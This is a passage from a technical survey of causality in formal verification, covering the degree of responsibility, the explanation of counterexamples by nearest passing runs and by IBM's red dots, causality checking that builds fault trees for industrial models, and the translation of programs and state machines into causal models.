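This sensible ranking comes from the approximation, since all three inputs have degree 1/2 under the exact definition. Fixing c at 1 counts as 2 and makes the output depend on d₁ alone, but the algorithm adds another 2 for switching off the other half of the circuit, even though fixing c has already done that. For c, it averages the counts from the two halves, a rule that Yadgar designed to favour inputs that reach the output by several routes. His experiments therefore test this rule as much as the degree of responsibility.

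He tried the method, RespSTE, with Intel's simulation tool Forte on a memory that looks up data by tag (1,152 one-bit storage elements and 5,064 gates) and an IBM calculator (2,781 storage elements and 56,960 gates). The first memory check was that a search finds a tag stored one step earlier. The result was initially unknown because the write signal and address at the second step were unknown, so the memory might have changed. RespSTE assigned symbolic variables first to the write signal and then to the four address bits, and the check passed.

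The comparison was with autoSTE, an earlier automatic method. Each pair of numbers gives RespSTE first and autoSTE second.

| Check | Result | Rounds of refinement | Variables added | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory 1 | pass | 2 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Memory 2 | fail | 5 / 7 | 11 / 11 | 5 / 20 |
| Memory 3 | fail | 1 / 3 | 8 / 13 | 3 / 17 |
| Calculator 1 | fail | 2 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 32 / 87 |
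| Calculator 2 | fail | 3 / 2 | 8 / 8 | 25 / 100 |
| Calculator 3 | fail | 1 / 1 | 8 / 8 | 43 / 220 |
| Calculator 4 | pass | 4 / 11 | 16 / 16 | 27 / 494 |

RespSTE was faster than AutoSTE in all seven checks, by a factor of between 1.5 and 18. Better choices of input explain only part of the speedup. RespSTE needed fewer rounds in three checks but more in one, and in the first calculator check it added five variables where two were enough. AutoSTE also slows the simulation because it works on Forte's own data structures, whereas RespSTE runs separately. The clearest evidence for the ranking is the last check, where RespSTE reached the same number of variables as AutoSTE in 4 rounds instead of 11. The test was small, covering only two designs and one competitor.

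### What the number measures

The degree of responsibility is a good measure of redundancy. A state with degree 1 is a single point of failure, while a degree of 1/100 suggests more redundancy than necessary. Chockler and colleagues propose that the designer of a fault-tolerant system might require every degree to be at most 1/3.

The highest degree of responsibility shows how many wrong labels the system is guaranteed to tolerate. Suppose the smallest set of wrong labels that violates the specification has m members. Each member becomes critical once the other m − 1 are wrong, so its degree is 1/m, and no state can have a higher one. If the highest degree is 1/3, the system will still satisfy the specification when any two labels are wrong at the same time. This guarantee covers only the kind of fault that the flips represent, and it doesn't show how likely those faults are.

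The degree of responsibility lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability. It is calculated from the smallest number of changes to what actually happened, not from everything that might have happened. If ten voters toss fair coins, there is a 252/1024 chance, or about 25%, that they split 5–5 and leave the eleventh to decide. That probability is the same whatever the final score, but the eleventh voter's degree is 1/6 after an 11–0 win and 1 after a 6–5 win.

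Degrees of responsibility also don't divide an outcome into shares, since they need not add up to 1. The winning voters' degrees add up to 6 after the 6–5 vote and to 11/6 after the 11–0 vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which a voter with a block of eight votes has degree 1 and another voter has degree 1/2. Methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain or cost, are better suited to assigning shares.

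Chockler and Halpern discuss what would happen if a court used the degree of responsibility to award damages. Suppose Suzy and Billy break a bottle worth $100. If their rocks hit it at the same time and either would have been enough, each has degree 1/2, which might suggest that each should pay $50. If it took both rocks, each has degree 1, though the damage is the same. American tort law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when another also caused the injury, and the owner may be able to recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

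Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame separately, as an agent's expected degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10 if they consider each rifle equally likely to have the live bullets. Neither measure includes the agent's intentions or how good the alternatives were, which Chockler and Halpern acknowledge would matter for a moral judgement.

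The controller's opening of the floodgate has degree of responsibility 1 for the flooded field whether the dam is strong or weak, provided that a burst would have flooded only the town. The degree is therefore the same whether opening the gate did more harm than doing nothing, as with a strong dam, or much less, as with a weak one.

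## Finding the cause of a failure on a counterexample, from 2003

When a check fails, the engineer has a trace to study, but reading it can take a long time. A hardware counterexample usually appears as a timing diagram, with a row for each signal and a column for each clock cycle. It can cover many signals and thousands of cycles, and nothing in it marks where the failure is.

*Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009), an IBM research report, describes the typical user as a verification engineer who checks a design that someone else wrote. She first wants to know at which cycle the formula fails and which of its conditions is to blame. If the formula is G ¬ERROR, she can scan a single row. It is much harder with a nested formula such as

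G((¬START ∧ ¬STATUS_VALID ∧ END) → X(¬START U (STATUS_VALID ∧ READY)))

This means roughly that after one transaction ends, the next must not start until the status of the first has arrived. To find a violation by eye, she has to compare four signals across several cycles. Groce, Kroening and Lerda point out in *Understanding Counterexamples with explain* that someone must then rule out a mistake in the specification, locate the bug and correct it.

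### The closest passing run

*What Went Wrong* (Groce and Visser, 2003) explains errors in Java programs by comparing a counterexample with similar runs. The tool collects runs that reach the same error at the same point in the program, and runs that pass that point safely. It reports what all the failing runs do and none of the passing runs do. In one example, a program releases a lock that it does not hold. Three steps occur only in the failing runs: the program skips taking the lock, decrements a counter that tracks the lock, and repeats its loop. The bug is the misplaced decrement, so the report includes the faulty line.

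The result depends on which runs the tool collects. In *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* (2004), Groce compared the counterexample with a single run, the passing run closest to it. His tool, explain, extends CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs. CBMC unrolls each loop up to a fixed number of times and gives every assignment its own variable. The program becomes a set of constraints on these variables, and a run is a list of values that satisfies them. A SAT solver then searches for a counterexample, which is a run that violates the specification.

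The distance d(a, b) between two runs is the number of variables whose values differ. The tool keeps the program's constraints, requires the specification to hold, and uses an optimising solver to find a run at the minimum distance from the counterexample. The differences between that run and the counterexample are the explanation of the failure.

*Error explanation with distance metrics* (Groce, Chaki and colleagues, 2005), a longer paper with the same title, gives the example of a program that should find the smallest and largest of three numbers. A faulty line stores a new smallest number in the variable "most" instead of "least". With inputs 1, 0 and 1, the program ends with least = 1 and most = 0, which violates the assertion least ≤ most. In the closest passing run, the second input is 1, so the faulty line does not run. The list of differences between the two runs includes this, which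 the programmer can use to find the bug.

A different counterexample can give a worse explanation. In Groce's version of the example, the closest passing run changed the third input to 0, which made "least" correct by luck. The faulty line had the same effect in both runs, so it was not on the list.

The method's idea of closeness comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed causation by comparing the actual world with the possible worlds most similar to it. For programs, an error in run a depends on an event if some run with neither is closer to a than every run with the error but not the event. Groce and colleagues prove that the error depends, in this sense, on the failing run differing from the passing run in at least one of the listed values. The proof works for any passing run, however distant, so closeness only keeps the list short and does not show that every item on it matters.

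A further step, Δ-slicing, therefore looks for the smallest subset of the differences that is enough to satisfy the specification. It may return variables that differed between the runs to their values in the failing run, but it keeps all other variables fixed. Keeping them fixed can work like a contingency in Halpern's 2015 definition. In the example of Suzy and Billy, the bottle survives only if neither child throws, so the initial list of differences includes both throws. But Billy's rock does not hit the intact bottle in either run. With that held fixed, slicing can restore Billy's throw, which leaves only Suzy's throw and its consequences on the list.

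Slicing can also remove information about inaction. Suppose the command to open the floodgate is a free input and the specification forbids flooding either the field or the town. With the strong dam, the closest passing run keeps the gate shut in the rain. With the weak dam, keeping the gate shut in the rain would flood the town, so the closest passing run has a shut gate and no rain. The engineer can see from this run that shutting the gate would not have been enough. But the town is dry in both the failing and passing runs, so slicing holds it dry and restores the rain. In both systems, the final explanation is the open gate, although keeping it shut would have been better only with the strong dam.

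### How well the differences locate bugs

Groce and colleagues tested the method on a 173-line component of TCAS, the collision avoidance system on US commercial aircraft. A standard collection of test programs includes 41 faulty versions of the component, five of which violated a partial specification from an earlier study.

Version 1 has > where the correct program has ≥. The violated assertion has the form "if P, then not Q", and the closest passing run avoided the violation by making P false, which revealed nothing about the bug. The researchers added an assumption that P holds and ran the tool again, and the first computed value to change was then on the faulty line. Four of the five versions needed such an assumption. One of the four also needed an assumption that TCAS was enabled, because the closest passing run otherwise avoided the error by disabling it.

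To score an explanation, the researchers imagined a reader who starts from the reported lines, follows the program's dependencies outwards, and recognises a faulty line on sight. The score is the fraction of the program this reader doesn't have to read, so higher scores are better.

| Faulty version | Counterexample alone | Closest run | Closest run, sliced | With assumptions | With assumptions, sliced |
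|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 31 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.88 | not needed | not needed |
| 41 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The zeros come from explanations that failed to explain the error. They listed the faulty line only because a changed input happened to affect it, and slicing correctly removed it. The high scores in the last two columns therefore depend on a person noticing a poor explanation and knowing what to assume. Two methods that rely on existing test cases averaged 0.31 and 0.48 on the same versions, but five versions of one small component are weak evidence for a general ranking.

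The researchers also tried to minimise the sliced list directly. This did worse, averaging 0.48 even with assumptions. The solver could now choose a drastically different run, such as one in which TCAS gave no advice, as long as few of the differences affected the assertion.

The larger test was on 2,987 lines of µC/OS-II, a real-time operating system kernel. A missing return statement let the kernel release a lock twice. CBMC's counterexample contained over 450 lines of text. The explanation had four lines, which pointed to the condition guarding the block where the return statement should have been. The explanation could not include the statement itself, since missing code has no values to compare. The explanation scored 0.99, but the counterexample already scored 0.97 because it was short and the program was large. When the score was based on the length of the counterexample instead, the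 explanation scored 0.81, and a perfect one would have scored 0.95.

The method lists differences as specific values, such as an input that changes from 2147483615 to 0, and the programmer has to work out the general condition behind them. *Explaining Abstract Counterexamples*, by Chaki, Groce and Strichman, extended the method to report changes in conditions on the program's variables instead.

### Causes within the trace

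Researchers at IBM concentrated on the verification engineer's first task, finding the failure in the trace. *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, by Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (conference paper 2009, expanded 2012), treats the trace as a table of values. A candidate cause is one cell of the table, written as a pair ⟨s, v⟩ of a state s and a variable v.

The definition concerns the first failure, which is the shortest prefix of the trace that no continuation can extend to satisfy the formula φ. If no finite prefix rules out φ, as when F p fails because p never holds, the definition uses the whole trace.

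- ⟨s, v⟩ is critical if flipping the value of v in s means that φ no longer definitely fails on this part of the trace. It may become true, or its value may depend on what comes next.
- ⟨s, v⟩ is a cause if there is a set A of other pairs such that φ still fails after someone flips all of A, and ⟨s, v⟩ is then critical.

The cause and every member of A must have a value that could contribute to the failure. That value is 0 for a variable that appears in φ without negation and 1 for one that appears negated.

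Suppose G(a ∧ b ∧ c) fails because all three signals are off at the first step. The formula still fails if only one signal is turned on, so no pair is critical. But if b and c were on, the failure would depend on a, so a is a cause. By symmetry, b and c are causes too.

This adapts the 2001 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, with the cells of the table as variables. As in the coverage analysis of states, no variable depends on another, so flipping one cell leaves the rest of the trace unchanged, even if the real system would have reacted to the change.

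### Walking through the algorithm

Deciding exactly which pairs are causes is NP-complete, because there may be exponentially many sets A to try. The engineer is waiting at the screen, so Beer and colleagues use an approximation whose running time grows linearly with the length of the trace and of the formula. It first rewrites the formula so that negations apply only to variables. Then it works through the formula recursively, collecting marks only from parts that fail:

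- For a variable p, mark p if it is off. For ¬p, mark p if it is on.
- For φ ∧ ψ, collect the marks of each part that fails. For φ ∨ ψ, collect the marks of both parts if both fail.
- For X φ, collect the marks of φ at the next step.
- For G φ, go to the first step where φ fails and collect its marks there.
- For φ U ψ, if both parts fail now, collect the marks of both. If φ holds, ψ fails, and φ U ψ also fails from the next step, collect the marks of ψ now and continue at the next step. At the end of the trace, collect only the marks of ψ.

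The formula a U (b U c) fails on the trace {a}{}^ω, where a is true at the first step and everything is false afterwards. It fails at the second step because a or b must be true at every step until c is, and all three are false there.

At the first step, a is true but b U c fails because b and c are both false. The algorithm marks b and c and moves to the second step. There, a is false and b U c fails again, so it marks a, b and c.

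| Signal | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| a | on | off, marked, a cause |
| b | off, marked, not a cause | off, marked, a cause |
| c | off, marked, a cause | off, marked, a cause |

The algorithm always marks every cause, but here it also marks b at the first step, which is not a cause. Because a is on at that step, b doesn't have to be on there for the formula to hold. If b or c were on at the second step, the formula would no longer definitely fail, whether or not b was on at the first.

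That verdict depends on the rule about which values A may contain. If A could also turn a off at the first step and c on at the second, the formula would hold only if b were on at the first step, so b would be a cause after all.

### Red dots in RuleBase PE

IBM built the method into RuleBase PE, its formal verification platform, which automatically shows the marks as red dots on every counterexample. According to Beer and colleagues, the bug report sent to the logic designer also includes the dots. The commercial versions in 2009 used an older variant of the algorithm.

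Beer and colleagues ran the new algorithm on three formulas based on real specifications, including the one about transactions, and in each case it marked exactly the causes. Each run took less than a second on the short traces shown in the paper. On longer traces, the time depended heavily on the formula:

| Formula | 1,000 cycles | 5,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that must hold at every step | under 2 seconds | under 2 seconds |
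| G(P1_ACTIVE → F P2_ACTIVE) | under 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| The formula about transactions | 70 seconds | not reported |

For the second formula, a trace five times as long took at least ten times as long to analyze, so the implementation's running time grew faster than the linear rate expected in theory. The researchers report that users found the dots helpful and relied on them, but give no measurements of the time saved. Groce and colleagues did not test their explanations on programmers either.

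### What the program adds

The formula G(req → X ack) fails on the trace {req}{ack}{req}{req}{}^ω. The red dots mark the request at the third step and the missing acknowledgement at the fourth. They show why the trace violates the formula, but not why the system failed to acknowledge the request. Finding that reason requires knowledge of the design, which later definitions of causes in system models use.

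For the same reason, the red dots cannot distinguish the two machines with the trace {a, b}{fail}^ω. If the specification is G ¬fail, the only dot for either machine is on "fail" at the second step. Adding a and b to the formula could produce more dots, but they would still be the same for both machines.

The distance method can distinguish the machines because its solver has to follow each machine's rules. The closest passing run omits a in the first machine and b in the second. But the method requires the program itself, in a form the solver can handle. For the µC/OS-II kernel, the solver's problem had 236,013 variables and 568,989 clauses. The explanation took 62 seconds, and slicing took another 59. IBM's method computes its red dots without the program, so it works with any model checker, and even with traces from simulations.

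## Causality checking and fault trees for industrial systems, from 2011

IBM's red dots explain a single counterexample. Companies that build cars, trains or aircraft need a broader analysis, because under standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles they must work out in advance how failures could lead to a hazard. An established method is the fault tree, a diagram with the hazard at the top, basic events such as component failures at the bottom, and logic gates in between. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if at least one of its inputs fails, and an AND gate does so only if they all fail. A priority-AND gate (PAND) also requires them to fail in a particular order.

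For example, an airbag that inflates without a crash can make the driver lose control. In a model of an airbag system from the supplier TRW Automotive, three of the basic events are:

- S: the chip that fires the airbag short-circuits.
- P: the transistor that supplies the ignition power sticks in the "on" position.
- F: the output of the firing chip sticks in the "on" position.

S alone inflates the airbag. P and F together also inflate it, but only if P comes first, because otherwise there is no ignition power when F occurs. The fault tree for these events has an OR gate whose inputs are S and a priority-AND (PAND) gate for P and F.

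A fault tree drawn by hand is only as complete as the engineers' list of possible failures. *From Probabilistic Counterexamples via Causality to Fault Trees* (Kuntz, Leitner-Fischer and Leue, 2011) showed how to compute a fault tree from a system model. In *Causality Checking for Complex System Models* (2012), Leitner-Fischer and Leue built the analysis into the model checker's search and called it causality checking. The fullest account is Leitner-Fischer's dissertation, *Causality Checking of Safety-Critical Software and Systems* (2015).

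### Causes with an order

In causality checking, a cause is a combination of events, written as a formula in event order logic. The logic has the usual "and", "or" and "not", plus an ordered "and", "a before b", which is true of an execution if a occurs and b occurs later. Other operators require a condition to hold up to an event, after it, or between two events. Every formula has an equivalent in LTL. For instance, "a before b" becomes F(a ∧ F b).

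The researchers' main example is a railway crossing. The gate should close when a train approaches, but it may fail, and cars enter whenever it is open. The hazard is a train and a car on the crossing at the same time. In one failing execution, a train approaches, a car approaches, the gate fails, the car enters and the train enters. To decide whether this sequence is a cause, the researchers adapt Halpern and Pearl's conditions:

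- AC1: Some execution contains the sequence and reaches the hazard.
- AC2(1): Some execution with different events, or a different order, avoids the hazard.
- AC2(2): Every execution that contains the sequence reaches the hazard, whatever else happens in it.
- AC3: No smaller part of the sequence meets these conditions.

All the alternatives are executions that the system model allows, so causality checking needs only the full set of executions, not an alterable model as Halpern and Pearl's definition does. The set of executions is enough to distinguish the two machines from the first section, with a as the cause of failure in the first and b in the second.

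The sequence at the crossing meets AC1 and also AC2(1), because a working gate would have kept the car out. But it fails AC2(2), because the car might leave before the train enters. The method then adds to the cause the condition that the car does not leave between its own arrival on the crossing and the train's. If several events must occur together to prevent the hazard, the method searches for the smallest set that does so.

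A separate order condition removes unnecessary requirements about order. If the same events also lead to the hazard in another order, the difference between the two orders is not part of the cause. At the crossing, it doesn't matter whether the train or the car approaches first. The method finds two causes:

- The gate fails while a train and a car are approaching, and the car enters and does not leave before the train enters.
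- A train and a car approach, the car enters, and the gate closes before the car has left. The train then enters.

In the second case no component has failed, so an engineer who considered only component failures would miss it.

Because the absence of an event can be part of a cause, the method can also show when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose the floodgate model has an event for the end of the day, when the weak dam bursts if it has rained and the gate is still shut. The cause of the hazard "the town floods" is then rain followed by the end of the day, with no opening of the gate in between. With the strong dam, the town never floods, so this hazard has no cause. In both systems, a second check for the hazard "the field floods" finds that opening the gate is part of the cause. The two checks show an engineer the risks of opening the gate and of leaving it shut, but the method does not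 compare those risks.

### From executions to a fault tree

The researchers' tool SpinCause extends SpinJa, a Java version of the model checker Spin. It handles requirements that a hazard never occurs, for which every failing execution is finite. As the search finds executions, the tool compares their sets of events and gives each execution a colour:

| Colour | Execution | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Green | safe, and contains no smaller failing combination | shows that the hazard is avoidable |
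| Red | failing, and every smaller combination is safe | candidate cause |
| Orange | failing, but contains all the events of a red execution | discarded, because it is not minimal |
| Black | safe, but contains all the events of a red execution | may reveal an event that prevents the hazard |

At the end of the search, the tool compares red executions with black ones to find events whose absence matters, and with one another to find which event orders matter. It works best with breadth-first search, which tries shorter executions first. When the tool finds a failing execution, it has already tried all the shorter ones, so it can store far fewer safe executions.

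The time SpinCause adds to the search grows with the square of the number of executions, and that number can grow exponentially with the number of transitions in the model. In the worst case, the method is therefore slow, like the exact methods for Halpern and Pearl's definition.

To draw the fault tree, the tool puts an OR gate under the hazard and gives each cause a branch. A single event becomes a basic event, an unordered combination becomes an AND gate, and an ordered one becomes a PAND gate. Fault trees cannot express everything that event order logic can, so the tool labels each PAND gate with a formula that gives the exact order.

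If the model includes failure rates, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the probability of each execution, and the probability of a branch is the sum over its executions. Some executions belong to more than one cause, such as when both the gate and the warning light fail at a crossing. The method gives this combination its own branch so that those executions aren't counted twice. In their airbag study, Kuntz and colleagues reduced 738 failing executions to five branches. Finding the executions took about 19 minutes, and building the tree took 1.3 seconds. Leitner-Fischer later saved time by finding the causes first and calculating probabilities only for those.

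A companion tool, QuantUM, takes diagrams in UML and SysML, two standard languages for describing software and systems, and translates them into the input language of the probabilistic model checker PRISM. It presents the causes as fault trees. According to the University of Konstanz's *Causality in Systems*, engineers had often introduced errors when translating by hand.

### Results on industrial models

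Leitner-Fischer and Leue tested causality checking in 2012 on an airbag model with 155,464 states. The model had 20,300 failing executions but only five causes. Breadth-first search with causality checking took 195 seconds and 3.5 gigabytes of memory, whereas model checking alone took about one second and 26 megabytes.

The 2015 version searches the model twice. It identifies the causes in the first pass, then determines which event orders matter. Leitner-Fischer ran it with ten parallel threads on five systems, including a smaller airbag model and an airport radar from Airbus Defence and Space.

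| Model | States | Failing executions | Causes | Model checking alone | With causality checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway crossing | 133 | 41 | 2 | 0.02 s, 9 MB | 0.74 s, 18 MB |
| Airbag | 2,952 | 1,399 | 5 | 0.18 s, 9 MB | 1.59 s, 19 MB |
| Embedded controller | 6,013 | 90 | 4 | 0.06 s, 9 MB | 0.75 s, 18 MB |
| Train odometer | 11,722 | 1,579 | 2 | 0.27 s, 10 MB | 1.44 s, 19 MB |
| Radar, one channel | 1,230,516 | 611,376 | 2 | 52 s, 8,467 MB | 50 s, 196 MB |
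| Radar, two channels | 46,389,412 | 15,285,473 | 2 | 659 s, 14,669 MB | 1,102 s, 6,967 MB |

The count of causes groups similar ones. The formula for the embedded controller has six alternatives, and the formula for the odometer has three. The older version of the method ran out of memory on the two-channel radar, although the computer had 144 gigabytes.

These figures show that the method can handle a model with 46 million states, but they do not isolate the computing resources used by the causal analysis. On both radar models, the check with causal analysis used less memory than the check without it, so the two programs probably differ in other ways too.

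### The need to explore every execution

Leitner-Fischer proves that the hazard follows whenever the events of a reported cause occur, and that every failing execution contains a reported cause. Both proofs assume the search has found every relevant execution. A breadth-first search stopped after d steps has found all causes with up to d events, but may have missed later events that would have prevented the hazard.

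He argues that this is acceptable in practice. Under ISO 26262, engineers usually don't need to consider more than two faults at once, so the short causes are the important ones. Missing a preventive event is also a fairly harmless error, since the engineer still learns about a dangerous combination.

The first argument needs care because the length of a cause includes ordinary events as well as faults. In one of the airbag causes, the microcontroller fails and then sends the three commands that power, arm and fire the airbag. This cause has four events but only one fault, so a search limited to three steps would miss it. Leitner-Fischer's experiments used limits of 15 and 20 events.

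Another response is to avoid listing executions one by one. Beer, Heidinger and colleagues, including an Airbus engineer, implemented causality checking with bounded model checking and a SAT solver, and report that it is efficient for large and complex models. Baier and colleagues mention an extension from hazards to any LTL requirement, and a related method for systems with timing constraints. For timed systems, Leue (2019) distinguishes causes that are events in an execution from those that are fixed parts of the model, such as a limit on how long a step may take. Engineers can also use the second kind to identify what to repair.

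### Minimal combinations and actual causes

The adapted conditions keep little of the but-for test. Leitner-Fischer notes in his proof that every failing execution has a safe beginning, which is enough to satisfy AC2(1). AC2(1) therefore never rules out a candidate. Most of the selection comes from the minimality condition, and a reported cause is in effect a minimal combination of events, and sometimes absences, that guarantees the hazard.

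Such a combination can include events that nobody would blame. In the radar system, the hazard is that air traffic controllers lose sight of an aircraft's track. In both causes, the radar picks up the aircraft, the system starts a track, one of two radar sources fails, and the system stops displaying the track. The first two steps are normal operation, and the last is almost the hazard. These three events remain in the cause because the algorithm compares whole executions, and every failing execution contains them.

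Kuntz and colleagues acknowledge that they compute the whole process leading to the hazard rather than only its root causes, because finding those exactly would take too much computation. They argue that this misses no real cause, and that the intermediate events help engineers see how a fault spreads.

The results also depend on which events the model contains. If it records only Suzy's and Billy's throws, each throw is a cause of the bottle shattering, and an execution with both throws matches both causes. If it also records whose rock hits, that execution matches only the cause "Suzy throws before Suzy's rock hits".

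The algorithm seems to miss some causes when the order of events matters, because it ignores order when it discards larger combinations. Suppose "a before b" leads to the hazard, while b followed by a is safe unless c comes next. The algorithm discards the failing execution b, a, c because it contains all the events of the shorter failing execution a, b. But "a before b" does not describe b, a, c, so no reported cause covers that execution.

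Safety engineers already use minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that together produce the hazard. For the embedded controller, where neither the order of events nor the absence of any event matters, causality checking finds essentially the same sets. The system shuts down if any one of its three processors fails, if the input processor has a temporary fault, or if two sensors or both actuators fail.

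For the airbag, the cut set {P, F} leaves out the order in which P and F must occur. If the two parts fail independently at low, constant rates, P comes first in about half the cases where both fail, so a calculation from the cut set would roughly double the probability of that branch. In the train odometer, the cause also includes the absence of detection, because a faulty speed sensor is dangerous only if the monitoring component fails before it has detected the fault. A list of the two failures would not show this.

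## Turning programs, transition systems and fault trees into causal models, from 2013

Causality checking compares whole executions, which means giving up much of Halpern and Pearl's definition. Other researchers kept more of the definition and looked for ways to fit systems to it. It requires a finite list of variables, an equation for each, and no cyclic dependencies. Programs and controllers rarely have that form. In a loop, a counter's next value depends on its present value. Several programs may also run at once, in an order that a scheduler chooses on each run, and a run can have any length.

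Giving each quantity a separate variable at each step removes the cycles but leaves other problems. If a program sends five messages in the observed run and only four in the alternative run, the variable for the fifth message has no sensible value there. If two senders swap places, the variable for "the first message received" describes a different event. Whoever translates a system into a causal model therefore has to decide what the variables are and what it means to intervene on them.

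### Fault trees

A fault tree is the easy case because it has no loops. The airbag tree, with a short circuit S and two stuck parts P and F, becomes two equations:

gate = P ∧ F

inflation = S ∨ gate

The context determines which parts fail, and an intervention switches a failure or a gate on or off. To represent the order of P and F, the model needs a separate variable, such as "P came first", which must also be true for the gate to switch on.

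In 2019 and 2020, Ibrahim and Pretschner applied satisfiability and optimisation solvers to causal models of fault trees and attack trees. An attack tree has the same shape as a fault tree, but its basic events are an attacker's steps. The 2015 version of the definition suits such solvers because one formula can express the search for a contingency. The formula changes the candidate cause, lets every other variable either follow its equation or keep its observed value, and requires the effect to be absent. In any solution, the variables that do not follow their equations are the contingency.

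Suppose all three airbag failures occurred. If only S is off, the gate is on whether it follows its equation or keeps its observed value, so the airbag still inflates and the formula has no solution. If S and P are both off, the gate can be off too, and then the airbag does not inflate. S and P together are therefore a cause, and so are S and F together. An optimisation solver can find a smallest cause directly by changing as few of the candidate variables as possible.

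Baier and colleagues describe a similar treatment of configurable software, where each feature is a variable that is on or off. A cause is a minimal set of feature settings such that every program with those settings shows the bug, while some other configuration avoids it. Users can then see which settings to change, and developers can see which feature's code to read first.

### Recorded traces of components

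*A General Trace-Based Framework of Logical Causality* (Gössler and Le Métayer, 2013) uses traces as its basic objects instead of translating systems into equations, and is designed for systems made of components. According to Baier and colleagues, researchers in this line of work consider Halpern and Pearl's definition a poor starting point for verification because it is propositional, meaning built from true-or-false statements.

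A later version by Gössler and Stefani adds "counterfactual builders", which specify the alternative scenarios to consider. A builder could presumably specify that the controller stays idle, as a comparison with inaction requires. Coenen and colleagues object that most work on causes in traces, including the 2013 framework, uses no contingencies and so cannot find true actual causes.

### Steps of a program

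In *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015), Datta, Garg and colleagues wanted to establish who should be held accountable for a security failure when several programs interact. Each program in their model is a list of numbered steps without branches or loops. A step computes something, sends a message or receives one. The log records which steps each program ran and which send matched which receive. An analyst can find out what would have happened by changing the programs and considering their runs, so the model has no structural equations.

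The first phase of the analysis looks for the shortest initial part of the log such that every run containing it violates the requirement. The cutoff can differ between programs. The second phase looks for steps in this part that do not matter. It replaces a step that receives a message with one that only returns an arbitrary value, since the step can't be deleted when later steps use the message. If the violation occurs whatever the value is, the step was needed only to let the program continue. A minimal set of remaining steps is an actual cause.

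For example, a program that must never send 1 sets x to 1, y to 2 and z to 3, then sends x. The first phase keeps all four steps, and the second keeps only the two that set x and send it.

In the main example, a user wants to log in to a server and asks three notaries whether the server's encryption key is genuine. The user's program accepts the key if at least two confirm it. An attacker intercepts the request and substitutes another key, all three notaries wrongly confirm it, and the attacker gets the password and enters the account. Datta and colleagues find three causes, each containing steps of the attacker, the user, the server and two of the notaries. The user is part of every cause despite having followed the protocol, so Datta and colleagues treat blame as a separate question and suggest finding the causes first, then removing those who followed the protocol.

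This test works in the opposite direction from Halpern's 2015 version, because it keeps the candidate and neutralises everything else. The example hides the difference, because a majority of three gives the same sets of notaries either way. Other rules for accepting the key would not:

| Confirmations needed | Causes among the notaries, Datta and colleagues | Causes among the notaries, 2015 version |
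|---|---|---|
| One | each notary separately | all three together |
| Two | each pair | each pair |
| Three | all three together | each notary separately |

Datta and colleagues prove that a cause always exists if a finite part of a run is enough to show the violation and the requirement ignores the relative order of steps in programs that do not communicate. The second condition excludes race conditions, where the order itself may cause the violation.

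A log also contains only what the programs did. When a controller leaves the floodgate shut and the weak dam bursts, this inaction can be part of a cause only if the controller's program has an explicit step for leaving the gate shut.

### Resetting outputs in a state machine

Coenen and colleagues adapted the 2015 version to finite-state machines and to violations of HyperLTL formulas. Their example is a small machine with a secret input h and two outputs, "secret" and "public". Each state has a different set of outputs, which can serve as its name:

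| Present state | Next state if h arrives | Next state otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| {} (start) | {secret} | {public} |
| {public} | {secret} | {secret, public} |
| {secret} | {secret, public} | {secret, public} |
| {secret, public} | {secret, public} | {secret, public} |

The requirement is observational determinism, which here means that the public outputs must always agree, because there are no public inputs. The model checker returns two traces that violate this:

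First trace: {}{public}{secret, public}^ω

Second trace: {h}{h, secret}{secret, public}^ω

The public outputs differ at the second step. In the second trace, h arrives twice, but only the first arrival has any effect, because the machine then enters a state that ignores its inputs.

Removing the first h is not enough to repair the second trace. Without it, the machine enters the state {public}, where it does react to the second h, and the public output is missing one step later than before. This is preemption, with the second h corresponding to Billy's rock. The value to hold fixed is the public output at the third step.

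To make such changes possible, Coenen and colleagues build a counterfactual automaton. They make one copy of the machine for each position of the observed trace, which they write as a finite beginning followed by a repeating loop. Each step leads from one copy to the next, and from the last copy back to the start of the loop. The automaton also has an additional "reset" input for each output. At every step it does the following:

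1. It finds the machine's normal next state for the present state and inputs.
2. For each output whose reset is on, it replaces the output's value with the observed value at that position.
3. It moves to the state that has the resulting outputs, in the next copy, and continues from there by the machine's ordinary rules.

| Step | Observed second trace | First h removed | First h removed, public output reset at step 3 |
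|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | input h, no outputs | no input, no outputs | no input, no outputs |
| 2 | input h, secret | input h, public | input h, public |
| 3 | secret, public | secret | secret, public |
| 4 onwards | secret, public | secret, public | secret, public |

The public outputs in the last column match those of the first trace, so the violation is gone. But the machine can never produce this run, because the input h always leads from {public} to {secret}, never to {secret, public}. Searching the machine's executions would not find the run either, since the second h takes effect in every real run that includes it without the first. To show that the second h played no part in the observed run, the analyst has to suspend one of the machine's rules for one step.

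A cause in this framework is a set of input events, each of which states that an input was on or off at a particular step of a particular trace. The set C must meet three conditions:

- Every event in C occurred in the counterexample.
- For some non-empty part of C and some set of output resets, reversing that part makes the traces satisfy the formula.
- No smaller part of C meets the first two conditions.

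The first h in the second trace is a cause. The absence of h at the first step of the first trace is also a cause, because adding h there would have turned the public output off in both traces. Outputs cannot be causes, so an engineer who wants to know whether a controller's command caused a flood has to model the command as an input to the rest of the system.

The construction also assumes that every combination of outputs has exactly one state. If some combinations have no state or more than one, the automaton allows fewer resets, and the reported causes may be less precise when several potential causes compete.

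### What the tool found

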